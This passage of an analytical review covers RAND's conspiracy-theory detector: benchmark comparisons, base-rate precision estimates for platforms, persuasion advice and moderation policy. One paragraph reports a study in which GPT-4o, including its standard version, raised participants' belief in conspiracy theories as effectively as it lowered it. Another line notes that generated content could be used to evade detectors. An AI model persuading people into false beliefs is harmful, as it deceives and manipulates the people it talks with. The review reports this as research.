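- Carabas, Nacu and colleagues (2026), in *psy detectives at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, compared features based on word lists with trained models, including DeBERTa, another relative of BERT.
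- Macko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, trained Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model with 32 billion parameters, and compared it with a small DeBERTa model.

| Team | Model | Added linguistic features | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko | Qwen3-32B | No | 0.78 |
| Marhoefer and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | No | 0.77 |
| Rabehi and colleagues | ModernBERT-large | Yes | 0.76 |
| Carabas and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | No | 0.75 |
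| Macko | DeBERTa | No | 0.75 |

These scores are comparable because they come from the same test posts. Rabehi and colleagues found that their extra features did not consistently improve results, and that simply training a strong model worked better than more complicated designs. Carabas and colleagues described the word-list features, used alone, as "transparent but weak", which also fits RAND's results for stance alone. The organisers' small model did gain from extra information. PsyCoMark's *Baselines & Evaluation* gives it an F1 score of about 0.63, or 0.67 when it also learned from the marked actors and victims. Extra features may help a weak model more than a strong one, which would explain why stance helped a BERT model with little training. None of these teams used RAND's 119 categories, so they haven't tested stance itself.

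Larger models brought only modest gains on this task. Macko's Qwen3 model has more than 60 times as many parameters as the small DeBERTa model but scored only 0.03 higher. In the unofficial ranking that Macko reproduces, 47 of the 52 entries scored between 0.71 and 0.80. Three did much better, and the winner reached 0.89, so higher scores are possible than most entries achieved.

Researchers already use current language models for this work. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) needed to find endorsements of 15 conspiracy theories in 7.6 million tweets. They adjusted their instructions to large language models to exclude tweets that only mentioned or criticised a theory, so they did not need a separate measure of stance. They report that the results matched human labels with high accuracy.

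Scores are not a sound basis for ranking RAND's hybrid against any of these systems. Its F1 score for promotion, 0.67, equals that of Diab's trained BERT, but a fifth of RAND's test posts were ordinary tweets, while all of Diab's came from conspiracy forums. PsyCoMark's scoring left out every post labelled "can't tell", which was 18 percent of the data and presumably the hardest part. *Detecting COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories with Transformers and TF-IDF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports MCC scores of 0.48 to 0.58 for a trained BERT, all above the hybrid's 0.46, but for different tasks on different tweets.

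Label quality also varies. When 13 graduate students labelled Telegram messages for *Conspiracy Frame* (2026), their average kappa was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Diab's coders reached 0.65 and 0.74 after training and discussion. Marcellino's team gave no such figure. A direct comparison would require running a fully trained model on RAND's 2,450 posts, which the team didn't publish.

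## Using a detector on a platform

Marcellino and colleagues expected platforms to use the topic output as an early warning that talk about a theory was rising, and the promotion output to find posts that needed a response. They also recommended that health workers and others use the posts to learn whom to talk to and about what. The acceptable error rate can differ greatly between these uses.

A detector used to measure conspiracy talk can misjudge many individual posts, because nobody acts on a single post, but its error rate must stay stable. If it wrongly counts the same share of posts every week, a real rise will still show. But the hybrid assigned 23 percent of the ordinary test tweets to one of the four theories. On a platform where most posts are about other things, such errors would make up most of the count, and a change in everyday chat could look like a change in conspiracy talk.

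In moderation, each mistake affects a person, and the harm depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Removing posts or suspending their authors requires very high precision, while adding a link to more information does little harm if the flag is wrong. If the platform only uses flags to choose which posts human moderators read, false positives waste the moderators' time, and they may never see a post the detector misses.

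For outreach, a detector can miss most of the relevant posts and still help, as long as it finds enough to show where people are talking and what worries them. Mistakes do more harm when someone contacts a person directly, since a parent who has only asked a question won't like being treated as a conspiracy theorist. Outreach also depends on how committed people are to a theory. Park and colleagues concluded from their interviews for Jigsaw that debunking works best on people with milder beliefs, and that extreme believers won't consider factual arguments at all. The hybrid's promotion score at best estimates how likely a post is to promote a theory, not how committed its author is.

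### One million posts

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform runs the hybrid on one million posts and that 1 percent of them, or 10,000, promote one of the four theories. In the test, the hybrid caught 67 percent of promoting posts (636 of 947) and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the others (312 of 1,503). At those rates, it would catch about 6,700 promoting posts and wrongly flag about 206,000 others, so only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

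The model's precision in the test was 67 percent partly because 39 percent of the test posts promoted a theory. Precision is br/(br + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of posts that promote a theory, r is recall and f is the share of other posts that the model wrongly flags. When b is small, precision depends far more on f than on r.

The 21 percent also reflects the mix of posts in the test set, only about a fifth of which were ordinary tweets. The hybrid flagged 10 percent of those tweets and 26 percent of the posts that discussed the four theories without promoting them. The table shows what these rates would mean for a million posts of different kinds.

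| Posts checked | Promoting (assumed) | Others wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform, overall test rate | 1% | 21% | 6,700 | 206,000 | 3% |
| Whole platform, rate on ordinary tweets | 1% | 10% | 6,700 | 100,000 | 6% |
| Only posts about the four theories | 10% | 26% | 67,000 | 238,000 | 22% |
| Only posts about the four theories | 50% | 26% | 336,000 | 132,000 | 72% |

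Real rates depend on a platform's mix of posts. An anti-vaccination forum might resemble the bottom row, and a general feed might resemble one of the top two. Even the 10 percent may be optimistic, because tweets from 2015 were unusually easy to tell apart from the rest. People would also dispute some of the "right" flags, since the COVID-19 label may cover posts about a laboratory accident.

The hybrid is more useful for choosing what human moderators read than its 3 percent precision suggests. Moderators would read about 212,000 posts instead of a million and still see two-thirds of those that promote conspiracy theories. At a minute per post, this would take about 3,500 hours. For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the hybrid would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.7 percent of the other posts, a thirtieth of its rate in testing.

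A platform could raise precision by searching for keywords first and running the detector only on the results. Buehling, Zhang and Heft (2025) took a similar approach in *Veiled conspiracism*, a study of how people discuss conspiracy theories online. They collected about four million documents using 237 search terms, and a trained classifier then kept only 45 percent of them as related to a conspiracy theory. However, a keyword search misses anyone who avoids the keywords.

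Low base rates also make promotion flags a poor measure of how common conspiracy talk is. A platform that knows its detector's error rates can estimate the real share of promoting posts as (s − f)/(r − f), where s is the share of all posts flagged, r is the share of promoting posts flagged, and f is the share of other posts flagged. In the example, s is 21.2 percent. The formula gives the correct share, 1 percent, if the platform uses the exact test value of f, 20.8 percent, but gives 2.6 percent if the platform rounds f to 20 percent. A test on 1,503 posts measures f only to within about two percentage points, so the true share could be between zero and about 5 percent.

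Changes in the number of posts promoting conspiracy theories are easier to track than the number itself, but only while the mix of other posts stays the same. The hybrid model wrongly flagged 34 percent of the posts about vaccines that didn't promote a conspiracy theory. If 50,000 posts about sport and films were replaced by news and questions about a new vaccine, the number of wrong flags would rise by nearly 12,000. By comparison, doubling the number of posts that promote conspiracy theories, from 10,000 to 20,000, would add fewer than 6,000 flags.

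### Whether stance lasts

All these figures hold only if the detector works as well on new posts as it did on the test posts. Marcellino and colleagues hoped that stance would help it do so, since BERT needs new training data when new names enter a theory. COVID-19 theories, for example, first involved a laboratory in Wuhan and later Bill Gates and 5G masts.

In support of this untested idea, they cite research by Hope and Witmore, who applied the same stance taxonomy to Elizabethan English. That research suggests that the categories can sort very old texts, but not that patterns a model learned from posts of early 2020 would still identify conspiracy theorists a year later. The team's election study had already given a reason to doubt this, since a model with stance failed on newer tweets.

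Buehling and colleagues provide some evidence on how much style varies. They followed two theories, the "New World Order" and white genocide (including its European version, the Great Replacement), from 2011 to 2021. They compared Twitter, seven partisan American news sites and the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. The 4chan archive begins in 2014. They scored style with LIWC, a program that, like RAND-Lex, counts words from dictionaries.

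Posts on 4chan had the most language of certainty in every period. On Twitter, certainty fell until 2015 and then rose. The researchers also listed the 500 most informative words on each platform and divided the number of words two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. For 4chan and Twitter, this overlap rose from 0.25 in 2014 to 0.46 in 2021. 4chan users wrote open slurs, while Twitter users more often chose coded words such as "globalists".

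The style of talk about a theory changes with the place and the year. A model that learned from 4chan how certain a believer sounds might miss believers on Twitter. A durable detector may still be possible, because the LIWC study used different categories from RAND's and compared platforms with each other, not believers with critics on the same platform. If believers sound more certain than their critics everywhere, a model trained on several platforms could learn that difference. Marcellino and colleagues collected posts from several platforms but published no separate results for each one. They proposed adding Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and 4chan.

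The share of posts that promote a conspiracy theory also varies by source. Two coders read a sample of the posts in Buehling's study and found that only about 5 percent of those from 4chan argued against a theory. Among articles from left-leaning news sites, 80 percent were neutral or critical, compared with 7 percent of those from right-leaning sites. A detector's precision would therefore differ between these sources even if its error rates did not.

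Moderation also changes how people write, because users at risk of a ban invent words or use coded ones. If a platform removed posts because a detector flagged them, its users would learn to avoid the language the detector flags. Marcellino and colleagues warned that malign actors might use machines to generate or disguise conspiracy content to evade detectors. Marcellino and other RAND researchers addressed the wider problem in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media Manipulation 3.0* (2023).

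### Four recommendations

Marcellino and colleagues ended with four recommendations for reducing the harm from conspiracy theories. They based these on the literature review and their reading of the posts, so the recommendations don't depend on the classifier being accurate.

Marcellino's team advises people to engage openly and with empathy by avoiding confrontation and acknowledging believers' emotional concerns, with a third party to facilitate the conversation if necessary. They cite Gesser-Edelsburg and colleagues (2018), who found that both supporters of vaccination and people hesitant about it preferred corrections that were transparent and addressed their concerns. They also cite Bessi, Caldarelli and colleagues (2014), who found that teasing by debunkers drove the most polarised believers to engage more with unfounded rumours. These studies are better evidence against mockery than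 for empathy, since people may prefer a kind correction without being persuaded by it.

The cited studies conflict on whether correcting false news works on believers. Giese and colleagues (2020) found that people with strong views on flu vaccination resisted information that contradicted those views. But Bode and Vraga (2018) reduced false beliefs about the Zika virus among conspiracy theorists by showing them corrective news stories. The evidence was more consistent for the general public. Walter and colleagues (2020) examined 24 attempts to correct health misinformation on social media and concluded that corrections can reduce its effects.

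The team suggests reaching conspiracy groups through their moderate members, because believers have their own experts and may ignore official ones. On vaccines, this means talking to people who are only "vaccine hesitant" and might pass the message on. For the white genocide conspiracy theory, the team suggests religious or political leaders with moderate views. The researchers compare this approach to companies' use of social media influencers, and cite research suggesting that people's social circles influence them more than mass communication does. They cite no trial of the method in a conspiracy group.

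The team recommends addressing the fears behind a conspiracy theory. For vaccines, this means explaining how researchers test safety and what the diseases do to unvaccinated people. For white genocide, the team thinks it may be more effective to answer the claim that minorities will annihilate white people than to promote racial equality, because persuasion has to start from the audience's values. This advice relies partly on the observation that believers and critics of white genocide argued with each other at length, but the believers may have enjoyed arguing without being open to changing their minds.

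### Newer evidence on persuasion

Before it commissioned RAND, Jigsaw was looking for ways to debunk conspiracy theories on a large scale. It was interested in Mick West, a retired video game programmer who patiently answers believers' technical arguments one by one. Park and colleagues concluded that a handful of hobbyists like West could never meet the demand.

Language models can now hold such conversations with any number of people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, or discussed an unrelated topic with those in a comparison group. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

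The effect also appeared in people whose belief was deeply entrenched and important to their identity. That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that facts don't persuade extreme believers. However, online survey participants may be less extreme than some of the people Park's team visited at home.

In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the model lost its effect when they stopped it from using evidence. In another, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Neither change made a significant difference to the effect. These results favour RAND's advice on corrections over its advice on finding the right messenger. Tone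 may still matter, since no version of the model mocked participants.

The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version produced similar results. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a theory.

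In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part. A platform would first have to find believers and persuade them to start a conversation. If it invited everyone the hybrid flagged in the first row of the table, about 97 in 100 invitations would go to people whose posts hadn't promoted a theory.

### The charge of infiltration

The advice about moderate members drew the most pointed criticism. A week after RAND released the study, The Sociable published *Google-backed RAND report recommends infiltrating & subverting online conspiracy groups from within* (2021), which argued that all four recommendations were ways to plant official messages and make them seem more organic. The article added that hiding where a message comes from may be one reason people distrust authorities.

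"Infiltrating" is an exaggeration. Marcellino and colleagues write of "outreach" to moderates, and their first recommendation is for "transparent" engagement, which The Sociable also quotes. They don't recommend false identities, secret membership or concealed sponsorship. But the passage about moderates doesn't specify whether they should disclose who approached them, a question the comparison with paid brand ambassadors naturally raises. The omission is odd because the team had looked for people posing as ordinary members of political groups in two earlier studies. Disclosure would also be prudent, since a group that discovered a hidden arrangement would have a new reason for distrust.

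The researchers proposed removing sarcastic posts from the training data so that the model could learn from sincere ones. The same article misreads this proposal, warning that they will be "going after sarcasm" next.

In *Conspirators versus Conspiracists*, Jacob (2021) objected that the researchers assume conspiracy theories are always wrong, and gave the laboratory-leak theory as his example. He has a point about their framing, because they describe conspiracy theories in general as replacing trustworthy information with untrustworthy information, though they set the question of truth aside when discussing aliens. Jacob gives no source for his own claim that there was "an actual conspiracy to bury evidence" of a leak. His objection still matters for moderation, because a detector trained on how people write can't check whether what they write is true.

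### What platforms do now

Meta and YouTube have moved away from policing claims just for being false. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and which appear only when people with differing views find them helpful. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals might have been mistakes. It said it would wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, and would require much more confidence before removing a post. A detector with a precision of 3 or 6 percent could not meet that requirement, so it could not be used for automatic removal.

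YouTube ended its separate rules on COVID-19 misinformation in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it would let creators return if YouTube had banned them under COVID-19 and election rules that are no longer in force. Some conspiracy theories can still break rules against hatred or incitement. In 2020 YouTube banned videos that target a person or group with a conspiracy theory that people have used to justify violence. That description fits the white genocide theory much better than theories about alien visits.

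Platforms don't always enforce their own rules. In 2026, Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* described how two fact-checking organisations reported more than 300 videos in French and Spanish. YouTube never answered, and TikTok restricted only a small minority. A post can therefore stay up after someone has found and reported it, in which case a better detector would change little. The videos were about climate change, so they don't show how either company treats RAND's four theories.

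No published source shows that Google deployed RAND's model on YouTube or anywhere else. The proxy stance model suggests that the team wanted Google to be able to use the hybrid model without RAND-Lex's dictionaries. RAND's summary of the 2021 article on Jigsaw's website describes an analysis of posts and mentions no product. Jigsaw's best-known public tool of this kind, Perspective, scores comments for qualities such as toxicity. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service only until 31 December 2026, because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a standalone tool.
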